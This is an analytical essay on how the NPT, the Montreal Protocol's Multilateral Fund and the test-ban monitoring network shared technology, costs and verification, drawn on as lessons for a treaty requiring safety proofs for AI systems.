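On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada and described the test as peaceful. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the following year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 called for safeguards on exports and for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. The guidelines are not a treaty, and the importing countries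 had no part in writing them. Developing countries complained that the group was a cartel and was rewriting Article IV.

Enrichment raises concern because a state that can make its own reactor fuel has already done most of the separation that a bomb requires. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need (figures from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*). Each uranium-235 atom therefore comes with about 142 others. Fuel for a typical power reactor is around 4% uranium-235, or 24 other atoms for each uranium-235 atom, so the enrichment plant has removed 118 of the 142. At 20%, where uranium starts to count as highly enriched, 4 are left. A practical warhead needs 80% or more.

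Treaty members had a further reason to feel cheated, because outsiders could buy almost as freely as they could. Article III requires safeguards on the exported items, but at first nobody took it to mean that an importer outside the treaty must open all its nuclear activities to inspection. Timerbaev notes that India, Pakistan and Israel could import nuclear materials and equipment while refusing full inspections. In 1978, the United States began to insist on *full-scope safeguards*, which cover all nuclear activities in the importing country. The suppliers' group adopted the condition only in 1992–93, so for more than twenty years a state could have much of the access without accepting the restraint.

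The American rule of 1978 also disrupted older contracts. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for the reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, for thirty years. After the law changed, there were repeated disputes over the shipments, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. This did not breach Article IV, because India had made no promise under the treaty. But it is a clear example of revocable access, since India already depended on imported fuel when its supplier changed the terms.

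In September 2008, after three years of American diplomacy, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope safeguards rule, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India kept its weapons and did not join the treaty, but it undertook to separate its civil reactors from its military ones, open the civil ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing.

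Supporters of the exemption could point to a real gain, because inspectors would see Indian reactors that had been closed to them. But treaty members without nuclear weapons had given up the option to build them in return for access, and India now had similar access without giving up its weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, although China went on building reactors there. The exemption suggested that a large market and a useful strategic position could get a state as much access as treaty membership.

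Meanwhile, the terms for NPT members grew stricter. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has reserved exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology for states that meet a list of conditions, and NPT membership is only one of them. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in a 2009 agreement with the United States. American officials later called such terms the "gold standard", but Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, concludes that Washington has hardly been consistent in its efforts to stop the spread of fuel-making.

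### Iran and the right to enrich

Iran's dispute with the United States over how far the first paragraph of Article IV protects uranium enrichment has become a matter of war and peace. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and the UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that it stop enriching. Iran replied that Article IV gives every party to the treaty an inalienable right to produce its own fuel. American governments have generally argued that the article does not mention enrichment, and that any such right depends on compliance with the rest of the treaty.

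The negotiating record supports Iran's position that the treaty permits enrichment. According to ACDA, American officials told the Australians that the treaty would allow enrichment under safeguards, the Japanese that it would not ban research and development on enrichment, and the Italians that they could still build a European plant. But the same officials refused to give Japan information on gaseous diffusion, then the main method of enrichment, because it was too closely linked to weapons. Washington accepted from the start that members might enrich uranium, but it never accepted a duty to help them. The record is less useful on the other American argument, because none of these assurances covered a state that had hidden its work from inspectors.

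A 2015 agreement let Iran enrich uranium and gave it relief from sanctions in return for a 3.67% limit on enrichment and a cap on its stockpile. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched some uranium to 60%. Uranium at that level has less than one atom of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, compared with about 140 in natural uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, and their targets included nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

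### Who pays for the help, and who guarantees the fuel

Poorer states receive much of the help promised in Article IV's second paragraph through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and expert advice in fields such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management. The agency pays for inspections mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute, but relies mostly on voluntary contributions for technical cooperation. Funding for the help offered in exchange for restraint is therefore less certain than funding for the inspections that verify it.

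The United States is the largest donor. Ford (2018), speaking as a US assistant secretary of state in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, put the country's additional voluntary contributions since 2010 at more than $374 million, or roughly $42 million a year. That is substantial for clinics and laboratories but would cover only a small part of the cost of a power reactor, which runs into billions.

The allocation of IAEA aid depends on more than need or good behaviour. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the treaty as a system of rewards for giving up nuclear weapons, but states qualify for the aid programme by belonging to the IAEA, not the NPT, so Pakistan has received help despite being outside the treaty. Getmansky finds that states receive more aid when they hold influential positions in the agency or make concessions on non-proliferation. The link with concessions suggests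 that the programme secures some restraint.

A uranium reserve in Kazakhstan is the most concrete attempt to protect states against a supplier withdrawing fuel, as happened at Tarapur. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019 at a plant in the east of the country. The agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, about enough for the first load of one large reactor. Donors paid some $150 million for the project, a third of it from the American investor Warren Buffett. A state can buy from the reserve at the market price if its normal supply has failed and it cannot find fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have full safeguards in force and no unresolved compliance issues.

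Sixty-six years after Eisenhower's speech, the agency had something like the bank he described, on a much smaller scale. The bank protects a compliant state from a commercial failure or a quarrel with one supplier. It does not help a state whose compliance is in dispute, which is when governments are most likely to cut off fuel. Some developing countries suspected that guaranteed supply was a first step towards asking them to give up enrichment, although the bank does not require this.

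### Does civil access spread weapons?

Suppliers justified all this narrowing by the danger that civil technology helps states to build bombs. Several researchers have tried to measure the danger.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) statistically analyzed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states receiving civil nuclear help are more likely both to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them, even when the help looks harmless, such as training for scientists or a research reactor. Brown and Kaplow (2014) found a similar association for IAEA technical aid related to the fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium ore to used fuel.

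Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked a different question and reached a more reassuring result. He compared states that had nuclear power stations, or were building them, with other states. Those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, among states that did pursue them, to succeed.

Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that two political effects work against this. First, a parallel weapons project is more likely to be detected, because foreign firms deliver equipment, inspectors visit, and intelligence agencies have known sites and scientists to watch. Second, a state with power reactors has more to lose from sanctions. The dependence that recipients resent may therefore help discourage them from seeking weapons. If suppliers made access impossible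 to withdraw, recipients would no longer have that grievance, but they would also have less reason to hold back.

Both findings can be true, because many civil agreements never lead to a power station. A state might train scientists and run a research reactor, and be less exposed to sanctions than one that depends on nuclear electricity.

Neither result establishes causation by itself, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements. Suppliers also choose their partners. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same kind of data to explain who receives help. It found strong evidence that suppliers act on strategic motives, such as strengthening their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and very little that they reward good standing on non-proliferation. States with dangerous enemies may want weapons for that reason alone. Statistical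 controls can reduce this problem, but they cannot show what the same state would have done without the help. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010) criticized Fuhrmann in the journal that had published him, and he replied.

Miller's result has a different weakness, which is that only around twenty states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each year one in 1,000 states without a power programme starts a weapons project, compared with two in 1,000 states with a power programme. The risk is twice as high in the second group, but a few decades of history could easily fail to show a statistically significant difference. Miller also attributes much of the good record to controls that worried governments imposed, so his finding is a poor argument for relaxing those controls.

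Civil nuclear cooperation can even set back a weapons effort. In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Hymans (2011) uses the case of Tito's Yugoslavia to argue that contacts abroad give a developing country's best scientists a way to leave. This emigration helped non-proliferation but harmed Yugoslav science, and it resembles the loss of verification engineers to foreign employers.

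On balance, the studies justify caution about sharing enrichment and reprocessing technology more clearly than a general reluctance to provide nuclear assistance. They also explain why the promise could never be as generous as Mexico wanted, because the technology offered as a reward could also be used to make weapons. Proof-checking programs are different because they do not bring their owners much closer to a dangerous AI system.

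### The 2026 review conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The 2015 meeting failed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 meeting over references to Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York on a text that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut from 13 pages to 8.

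One bracketed paragraph of the draft was never agreed. The United States insisted on its statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the statement and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The dispute reflected each side's complaint about the bargain. The United States held that Iran had claimed the rights of a member while violating its duties, and Iran objected that two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities that a member had placed under inspection. Viet withdrew the text on 22 May rather than force either side to block it in public.

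At the review conference, the five nuclear powers quarrelled over testing and arsenals but worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages on the urgency of disarmament and on a successor to New START among those removed or weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its obligations under Article VI.

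Observers differ on how much Iran contributed to the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) treats the conflict as the main cause but adds that another dispute might have done the same damage. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an account of the last day, describes a final draft so diluted that many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly minded losing it. None of these accounts cites the amount of technical help for poorer members as a cause. The disputes were about who had kept to the limits and whether the five nuclear-weapon states would ever accept limits of their own.

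The treaty remains in force, and its members will hold their next review in 2031. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises whatever happened to Article VI.

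## Paying for compliance under the Montreal Protocol

Article IV of the NPT promised help without naming a sum or a body to decide who should get it. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol eventually agreed on both. The treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and widely used, from refrigerators to electronics factories. Developing countries used little of them in 1987, but their demand was about to grow quickly and could have cancelled out the cuts that rich countries were making.

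### Ten extra years

The treaty first offered poorer countries more time to comply. Rich countries had to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could comply ten years later. In the meantime, rich countries could produce 15% above their own limits to supply these developing countries, which reduced the need to build new CFC plants there.

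Allowing developing countries to delay compliance postponed the cost but did not remove it, and this was not enough to persuade many of them to join early. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) notes that, apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990.

The grace period also had a drawback. By 1997 African governments were complaining that imports of used CFC refrigerators tied buyers to a technology that was being phased out. If a proof requirement for AI systems included grace periods, suppliers might similarly sell their unproved systems to the countries with the longest ones.

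### The fund and its rule

India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's population, made clear they would join only if there was enough money. In 1990 their delegations drafted terms that included payment of the extra costs, about ten years' grace and a commitment to make the technology available. That June, a meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund. Members set its budget for 1991–93 at $160 million, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. The additional sum was about four cents for each person in the two countries, although both could expect more in later rounds. China joined in 1991. India became a party in September 1992, according to *National Strategy for Transition to Non-CFC MDIs*, an Indian presentation on replacing CFCs in inhalers.

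The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the costs a country has only because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory is due for a new production line, which would cost $1 million with CFCs and $1.3 million without them. The fund would pay the $300,000 difference, and the factory would pay the rest.

An executive committee decides which costs qualify for funding. Seven of its fourteen members come from developing countries and seven from donor countries. They aim for consensus, and if they vote, both groups must agree, so neither can approve funding or set its terms alone. Importing countries have no such say over the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines.

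The costs were modest and easy to compare. Based on OECD figures, the World Bank's projects in 1997 cost at most $5 for each kilogram of annual chemical use they were meant to eliminate, and the UN Development Programme's cost about $8, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. But spending was slow, and the UN programme had paid out only $62 million of its $158 million by mid-1997.

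Donors had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that members agreed in 2023 on the largest budget so far, just under $1 billion for three years.

Members agreed on a smaller budget for the next period, 2027–29, when they met in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports a total of $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers 41% to 57% of it. The secretariat calls the support adequate, but many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición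 de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The large carryover suggests that slow spending, as well as reluctant donors, may have held down new contributions.

### The ban on trade with non-members

The treaty also penalized states that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. From January 1990 members could not import the main CFCs from non-members, and from January 1993 they could not export those CFCs to non-members. Members also agreed to stop importing from non-members listed products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by submitting data showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

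Negotiators had considered going further and banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993 the expert panel advised against it. Electronics factories, for example, used CFCs as cleaning solvents, which left no detectable trace in the finished product.

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat of a trade ban worked because other states believed it. Members had their own reason to enforce the ban, since without it producers could move to a non-member country and export to members from there. He writes that members never had to impose it. The ban was formally in force, but by 1997 non-members had only about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer.

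Barrett, writing for Policy Exchange, explains that the treaty needed both inducements because the money left a developing country no worse off for joining, while the trade ban penalized it for staying out. For example, if compliance costs a country 10 units, the loss of trade costs it 4, and the fund pays the full cost of compliance, the country loses nothing by joining and 4 units by staying out.

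| Inducement | Result of joining | Result of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 | 0 | Stay out |
| Ban only | −10 | −4 | Stay out |
| Fund only | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| Fund and ban | 0 | −4 | Join |

The table leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, because a small country gets nearly all of that benefit whether it joins or not. It also treats the loss of trade as fixed, although the loss grew with every new member because non-members had fewer countries left to trade with.

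### How much did the money do?

The timing suggests that the money was essential to getting China and India to join. The treaty had threatened a trade ban since 1987, but few developing countries had joined before the fund existed. Participation then rose rapidly. China and India also had large domestic markets, so they probably had less to fear from the ban than smaller exporters.

South Korea is the best case for the ban. It was on its way to making all the CFCs it needed, with domestic production rising from 36% of consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. Early estimates put the cost of adapting well above what it could expect from the fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992, while the ban on goods made with CFCs was still under consideration.

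The OECD concludes that nobody can precisely separate the effects of the fund and the ban, since the grace period, technical help and public concern about ozone also influenced countries. Its account still suggests that the fund first brought in China and India, and that the ban then made joining the better choice for almost everyone else. A proof requirement that relied on a ban from the start would have little force until some large states had joined for other reasons.

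### Who owned the substitutes

Funding did not settle who would own the new technology. India wanted the treaty to compel Western companies to share it. An opinion article in The Hindu recounts that industrialised countries regarded this as "environmental blackmail", and that the demand failed after China softened its position. Developing countries had asked for transfer on "preferential and non-commercial terms" but got a pledge of "fair and most favourable conditions", which left room for a commercial price.

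According to Down To Earth's *The gas game*, the owners of patents on HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs in air conditioning, asked Indian firms for prohibitive rates for the technology, and the fund would not pay for royalties and patents. Two Indian producers, SRF and Navin Fluorine, helped pay for research at a public institute so that they could make HFC-134a themselves. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* criticizes the fund for supporting such research only if the country promised never to ask for money for technology transfer in that sector, even if the research failed. HCFCs, a cheaper group of substitutes, damaged ozone less than CFCs did, but the treaty later scheduled them for elimination as well, so factories that chose them faced a second conversion.

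IGSD's *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014) is more optimistic, arguing that patents have not historically stopped developing countries from expanding production. Because these countries convert later, many patents have expired by the time they start. Firms can also form joint ventures or buy licences, and the Japanese company Daikin offered free access to some of its patents on another refrigerant. This is more reassuring for firms that can wait until the grace period ends than for those that want to export sooner. The dispute returned with the next generation of car refrigerants. Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other* put the price difference between the new chemical and HFC-134a at about $50 per kilogram and warned of dependence on three foreign companies.

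The main tools for proofs are already free. The expensive private inputs would be the strongest AI models and the suppliers' design data, which a state may need to write a specification or match a proof to a machine. If a fund excluded licence fees, as the Multilateral Fund reportedly did, poorer states might have trained engineers but not the models or design data they need.

### The bill for twenty proofs

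A fund could apply the incremental-cost rule to a proof requirement. A hypothetical state, for example, might operate 20 AI systems covered by the requirement, such as controllers for its power grid and water supply. The figures below are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Per system | 20 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and local world model | $300,000 | $6.0 million |
| Finding the proof | $80,000 | $1.6 million |
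| Checking the proof and keeping records | $20,000 | $0.4 million |
| Less testing that the proof replaces | −$50,000 | −$1.0 million |
| **Incremental cost of first certification** | **$350,000** | **$7.0 million** |
| **Incremental cost of upkeep, each year** | **$90,000** | **$1.8 million** |

The state would have tested its systems anyway, so the fund subtracts the cost of the tests the state no longer needs. For upkeep, the example assumes that a quarter of the original work has to be redone every year because each system and its surroundings change. That costs $100,000 a year, or $90,000 after subtracting the $10,000 saved on repeat tests.

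First certification is the easy part to finance because, like converting a factory, it has a definite price and an end date. A fund could pay for all of it. But over ten years the state would also face nine years of upkeep, costing $16.2 million. A fund that paid only for the first certificates would cover 30% of the ten-year total of $23.2 million.

If AI made the search for proofs free, the initial cost would fall to $5.4 million and annual upkeep to $1.4 million. The ten-year total would still be $18 million, because most of the work is describing local conditions and deciding what is safe.

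The Multilateral Fund offers some precedent for paying recurring costs. By 1997 it was supporting government ozone offices in about 50 countries, and a proof fund could likewise pay for a small national team of specifiers and auditors. The risk is that donors lose interest. If they funded upkeep in the same proportion as the Kigali package funds estimated need, the state would have to find between $0.8 million and $1.1 million a year itself. Otherwise, the certificates for nine to twelve of its 20 systems would lapse, and it would lose the use of those systems because of a budget decision made abroad, even though it had kept all its promises.

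The fund would also have to decide what counts as a system. A refrigerator factory is hard to invent, but a ministry could split its software and register 40 systems instead of 20. Payments above cost make such problems worse. Barrett cites research on the Clean Development Mechanism, which rewarded emission cuts with tradable credits under the Kyoto climate treaty. Some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product, HFC-23, as from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant. Paying only agreed costs, as the Multilateral Fund does, removes most of that incentive.

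### Where AI differs from refrigerants

Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, and replacing the chemicals responsible cost little compared with the skin cancers it would prevent. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the substitutes. In October 1986, eleven months before governments agreed the treaty, DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that alternatives could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives.

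Industry nevertheless insisted that acceptable alternatives did not exist, but conversion was faster and cheaper than expected. Predictions that proofs will stay too expensive may also be wrong. The comparison with refrigerants is fairly good for a controller with a clear safety limit, but it fails for a general-purpose language model because no proved version exists, so a fund has no price difference to pay. Barrett recommends separate climate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. By the same reasoning, a proof treaty would work better if it started with a few kinds of controller rather than all advanced AI.

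A trade ban could answer part of the objection to a proof requirement by giving developers less reason to move to states outside the treaty. Members would refuse to buy AI services from non-members, and some proposals would also deny those states advanced chips. But software can cross a border without passing through customs. Members would also struggle to tell which products were made with unproved AI systems, the same problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs. A bridge design or a drug need not carry any trace of the system used to produce it.

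The hardest difference to manage is that AI systems keep changing, and so do the specifications they have to meet. The ozone treaty had a milder version of this problem. HFCs replaced CFCs without harming ozone but proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed in Kigali to reduce them too. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans for these reductions in 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Donors are still paying more than three decades after London, although each chemical has a schedule. A proof about an AI system has to be maintained for as long as the system is in use.

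The treaty's procedure for changes would only partly suit a proof requirement. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical, and the change binds all of them six months later. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. If a proof treaty handled stricter specifications in the first way, a change could invalidate certificates that a poor state had just obtained. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. A proof treaty could make this a firm rule by providing that a new specification would not bind poorer members until the fund had agreed to pay for the new proofs. Some systems would then run for longer under outdated specifications, so the rule would need an exception for urgent dangers.

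## Shared monitoring data under the nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose. Few states could detect a distant explosion on their own. Members jointly fund a single monitoring network, and each has a right to all of the network's data, whereas the Multilateral Fund paid each developing country to convert its own factories. The network is probably the most developed example of shared verification infrastructure. It has been running for more than two decades, although the treaty has never entered into force.

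### The stations and who owns them

The treaty's planned monitoring network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the treaty's provisional organization in Vienna, describes the network's status at the end of 2025.

| Facility | What it records or does | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Vibrations in the ground, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
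| Auxiliary seismic station | Vibrations in the ground, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive material in the air | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Analyses samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **337** | **307** |

The seismic and sound sensors can locate a release of energy, but its source could be a mining blast. Radioactive material shows that an explosion was nuclear, but an underground test may let very little of it escape. Half of the radionuclide stations will therefore also monitor noble gases such as xenon, which seep through rock more easily than particles do. Of the 40 planned noble gas systems, 26 are certified.

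Under the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), each monitoring station belongs to the state that hosts it or takes responsibility for it, and that state operates it under the authority of the organization's secretariat. Members share the data and most of the cost. Because the host runs the station, it has some power over what other members see. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data within days of an explosion at a missile-testing site in the north of the country.

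### From a sensor to a ministry

A station sends its readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time, over a closed network of satellite, mobile and land connections. Software there picks out signals and groups those from the same event. Because vibrations reach different stations at different times, the software can calculate where they started, and data from more stations make the location more precise. Analysts then correct the results by hand and issue them in a bulletin of reviewed events.

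The same network carries the raw readings and the bulletins to national data centres, the institutions that governments choose to receive and interpret them. It carried about 36 gigabytes a day in 2025.

The treaty promises every member "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all stored data, regardless of the member's technical or financial means. Members can also ask for the methods the data centre uses. They pay nothing extra for the standard bulletins and services but must cover the cost of anything beyond them. Signatories already have this access provisionally.

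States have equal access to the recordings, but the recordings have gaps. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that average data availability in 2024 was 88% for the primary seismic stations and 84% for the auxiliary ones. At 88%, a typical primary station goes about six weeks a year without usable data.

### Who decides what a signal means

The secretariat collects, analyses and reports the monitoring data, but the treaty gives it no power to declare that a state has broken the ban. Each member draws its own conclusions. A member that suspects a violation can ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. An inspection request may rest on the shared data, the member's own intelligence or both.

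An executive council of 51 member states would then have 96 hours to decide whether to approve the inspection. Approval needs at least 30 votes in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The inspectors would report facts, and the council would consider whether anyone had violated the treaty.

There is a good case for this split. Large states were very unlikely to agree to let international officials rule that they had broken the treaty, and analysts who don't issue verdicts are under less pressure to slant their results. But the split suits some members much better than others.

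A council member with no seismologists of its own could have a single day to assess the accused state's explanation, because that state may take up to 72 of the 96 hours to give it. The member's government would have the secretariat's bulletin, the accused state's account and whatever friendly governments chose to tell it, and it might well vote with its allies.

Making an accusation would be harder still. A state that suspected its neighbour would have to assemble a technical case and persuade 30 governments, many of which would consult their own analysts. If the council found the request frivolous or abusive, it could charge the state for the preparations and suspend its right to ask again, so a government unsure of its own analysis has some reason to keep quiet. Such a government could ask the data centre for a special study of the event, which the treaty's protocol provides for, but in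 2025 the centre was still preparing some of the software for these studies.

The rules for allocating council seats also favour more capable states. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats on the basis of nuclear capabilities, and may also consider monitoring stations, expertise and budget contributions. With rounding, this makes at least 20 of the 51 seats. One seat in each region rotates in alphabetical order, so a small state will eventually get a turn. Africa has ten seats for 54 states, while North America and Western Europe have ten for 28.

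Members of a proof treaty would have less to argue about when checking a proof, but they would face the same difficulty in judging a specification.

### Learning to read the data

The CTBTO tries to narrow the gap with training, software and equipment. By its count, it has trained more than 12,700 data centre staff and station operators since 1999. In 2025 it ran 24 events for around 560 people, including workshops in French and Spanish. It also paid for 16 experts from countries such as Ghana, Cuba and Madagascar to join the technical working group in Vienna that discusses how to run the system.

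The analysis software comes free in a package called "NDC in a box", where NDC stands for national data centre. Its program for reading radiation measurements is the same version that analysts in Vienna use. Richer members supply some of the tools. For example, the US national data centre provided a program for examining seismic events, and experts from 25 national centres tested it. States that lack computers to run the software can get those too. In 2025 the CTBTO installed donated systems in ten countries, including Mexico, South Africa, Yemen and Solomon Islands.

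It is hard to tell how many governments can now interpret the data, because no public count of working national data centres appears to exist. In August 2025, 153 of the 187 signatories had access, with about 2,000 authorized users between them, but access does not show that a state can interpret the data. The CTBTO says some of the 153 make limited use of what they receive.

In 2022 the organization started a programme to give every signatory a working centre. By the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set up or revive a centre, 19 states had received equipment, and 13 had created or reactivated accounts. Some of these states had acquired this capacity before and lost it. Helping another 34 states would take about eight years at the programme's average pace, or 17 years at the pace of 2025, when it helped only Somalia and Latvia.

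This is slow progress after nearly thirty years of free data. The CTBTO is now studying how much the new centres use the data, which should be a better measure than course attendance.

### Dividing the bill

The 2025 budget was $139.3 million, and members froze it at that level for 2026. They provided about $3.1 billion from 1997 to 2025, and roughly 80% of it went to verification.

Members pay according to the United Nations budget scale, adjusted for differences in membership. On the UN scale, the largest contributor pays 22% and the smallest pay 0.001% each. At those rates, the largest contributor would pay about $31 million of the treaty organization's 2025 budget and the smallest about $1,400 each. An equal split would have cost each signatory about $745,000. A poor state therefore pays almost nothing for the data, and its main expense is employing someone who understands them.

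Auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of all stations, are the exception to this generous arrangement. CTBTO pays to transmit and authenticate their data, but the treaty requires the hosts to pay for running and repairing them, which some could not afford. CTBTO acknowledges that this is a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations don't belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping. Two Indonesian stations came back into operation in 2025, and stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to stabilize them.

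Payments have also become less reliable. By the end of 2025 members had paid about 84% of that year's contributions, compared with around 94% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. The station equipment is ageing. CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate it during the year, and members gave up $9.9 million of an old budget surplus to help sustain the network. According to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026), the EU told a meeting in Vienna in August that it was worried about the frozen budget, and called on states in arrears to pay what they owed.

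### Six tests that North Korea announced

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. CTBTO's figures for the first and last tests show how much the network had improved. Twenty-two stations helped locate the 2006 explosion, which had a magnitude of 4.08, and 189 helped locate the 2017 explosion, which had a magnitude of 6.07. The area in which the explosion had probably taken place shrank from 880 to 109 square kilometres.

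Part of this improvement came from the larger explosion in 2017. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a difference of two means roughly a hundred times as much ground motion, which distant stations detect more easily. Many more stations were also operating by 2017. The precision matters because the treaty's protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, and the 2006 estimate would only just have fitted within that limit.

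Signatories received the recordings of North Korea's nuclear tests in near real time and the reviewed bulletins by the agreed deadlines. A government with no sensors in Asia could therefore look at the same evidence as the United States or China. The tests are weaker evidence of how signatories would judge a disputed event, because North Korea announced them.

### Two small tremors near Lop Nur

A harder case arose in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that another American official put the time of the alleged test at 9:18 GMT and its magnitude at about 2.75.

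Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, confirmed that the network had detected something at that minute. In a statement of 17 February, CTBTO (2026) described two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, with coordinates about 60 kilometres apart. Floyd said that the network can identify explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and that these events were far below that level. The data alone could not establish their cause.

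Outside experts did not settle the matter either. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in images of the site. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined the seismic record with a technique that finds weak events by comparing signal shapes. He set out three possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or there was no event.

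The treaty lets states use their own satellites and sensors, and forbids others to interfere with them. States that have such equipment keep a considerable advantage. The United States could choose when to make its accusation, which came more than five years after the event, and how much evidence to release. Other governments could check the seismic part of the claim against the shared record, but if the Americans also had secret intelligence, nobody else could assess it. Shared data limited what a powerful state could assert without contradiction, but did not give a poorer state the means to reach its own conclusion about a very small explosion.

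An inspection might have done so. But inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force.

### A working network without a binding treaty

The treaty nearly failed in August 1996, when India blocked the consensus that negotiators in Geneva needed. Supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, a step that IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls an unusual ending to the process. The Assembly approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

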